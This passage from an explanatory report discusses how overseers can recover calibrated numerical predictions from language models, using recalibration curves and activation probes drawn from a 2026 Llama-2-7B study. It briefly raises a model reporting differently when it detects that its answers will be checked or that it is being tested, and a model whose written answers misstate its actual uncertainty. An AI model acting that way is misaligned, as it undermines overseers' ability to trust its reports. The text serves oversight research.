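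A recalibration curve can fail when the tasks change, as Moon's did when he fitted it on one set of factual questions and used it on another. It also fails if the model reports differently when its input indicates that someone will check the result. One safeguard is to collect reports in ordinary use and choose at random, after each report, which cases to follow up, so that the input can't indicate which reports will be checked. This works for brakes, which a mechanic can inspect, but not for dangers whose outcomes take years to appear or that almost never occur.

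### Reading the distribution from activations

A model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing a prompt, may contain more information than the single number it writes. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested whether they could read a whole distribution from these activations. They gave the language model Llama-2-7B several series of numbers to continue and recorded the activations in its last eight layers before it wrote anything. They also had the model produce 100 possible next numbers for each series.

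They then trained a *probe*, a small separate network that takes the activations as input, to predict seven quantiles of those 100 numbers. They trained it on the pinball loss, with one cost ratio for each quantile. The probe also predicted each quantile's order of magnitude separately, because the series ranged from fractions to the thousands.

On artificial series, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the numbers the model produced. The researchers also tested the probe on about 45,000 series from 31 real datasets, including births and airline passengers.

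| Data used to train the probe | Share of the model's numbers inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Other series from the same real datasets | 88.5% |
| Different real datasets | 82.1% |
| Artificial series only | 67.7% |

The probe therefore works well on familiar data but loses accuracy as the data change. Once trained, it also takes little compute to run. In a separate test on artificial series, a probe for the mean predicted the actual next value about as well as the average of 20 to 25 numbers the model wrote. But each language model needs its own probe, and the overseer needs access to the activations, which developers of closed models seldom give.

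The main limitation for this report's question is that the 88.5% measures how often the intervals contained the model's own numbers, not real outcomes. A probe trained this way recovers the distribution of what the model would write, which need not be its belief. For example, a model that has fully learned the nine-to-one pinball loss writes 23.0 hours every time for the fault search. All 100 samples are then 23.0, so an accurate probe gives 23.0 for every quantile, although the model's information supports a range from almost nothing to several days.

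The two distributions are more likely to agree in a model trained only to predict text. Such a model is penalised by the logarithmic score on each next piece of text. This score is strictly proper, so at the optimum the model writes each number as often as it would follow the preceding text in the training data. Later training with a lopsided reward can make the two distributions differ. Piskorz and colleagues did not test a model trained with such a reward.

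An overseer could instead train the probe to predict real outcomes, using a proper score. If the activations still distinguish an easy search from a hard one, the probe can learn the difference even when the model's written answers are the same. The probe would need at least as many known outcomes as other forms of recalibration, and probably more, because it has many more inputs. It might also pick up information that the model never uses in its answers. If the activations differ when the model recognises a test, a probe trained on test questions could give wrong readings in ordinary use.
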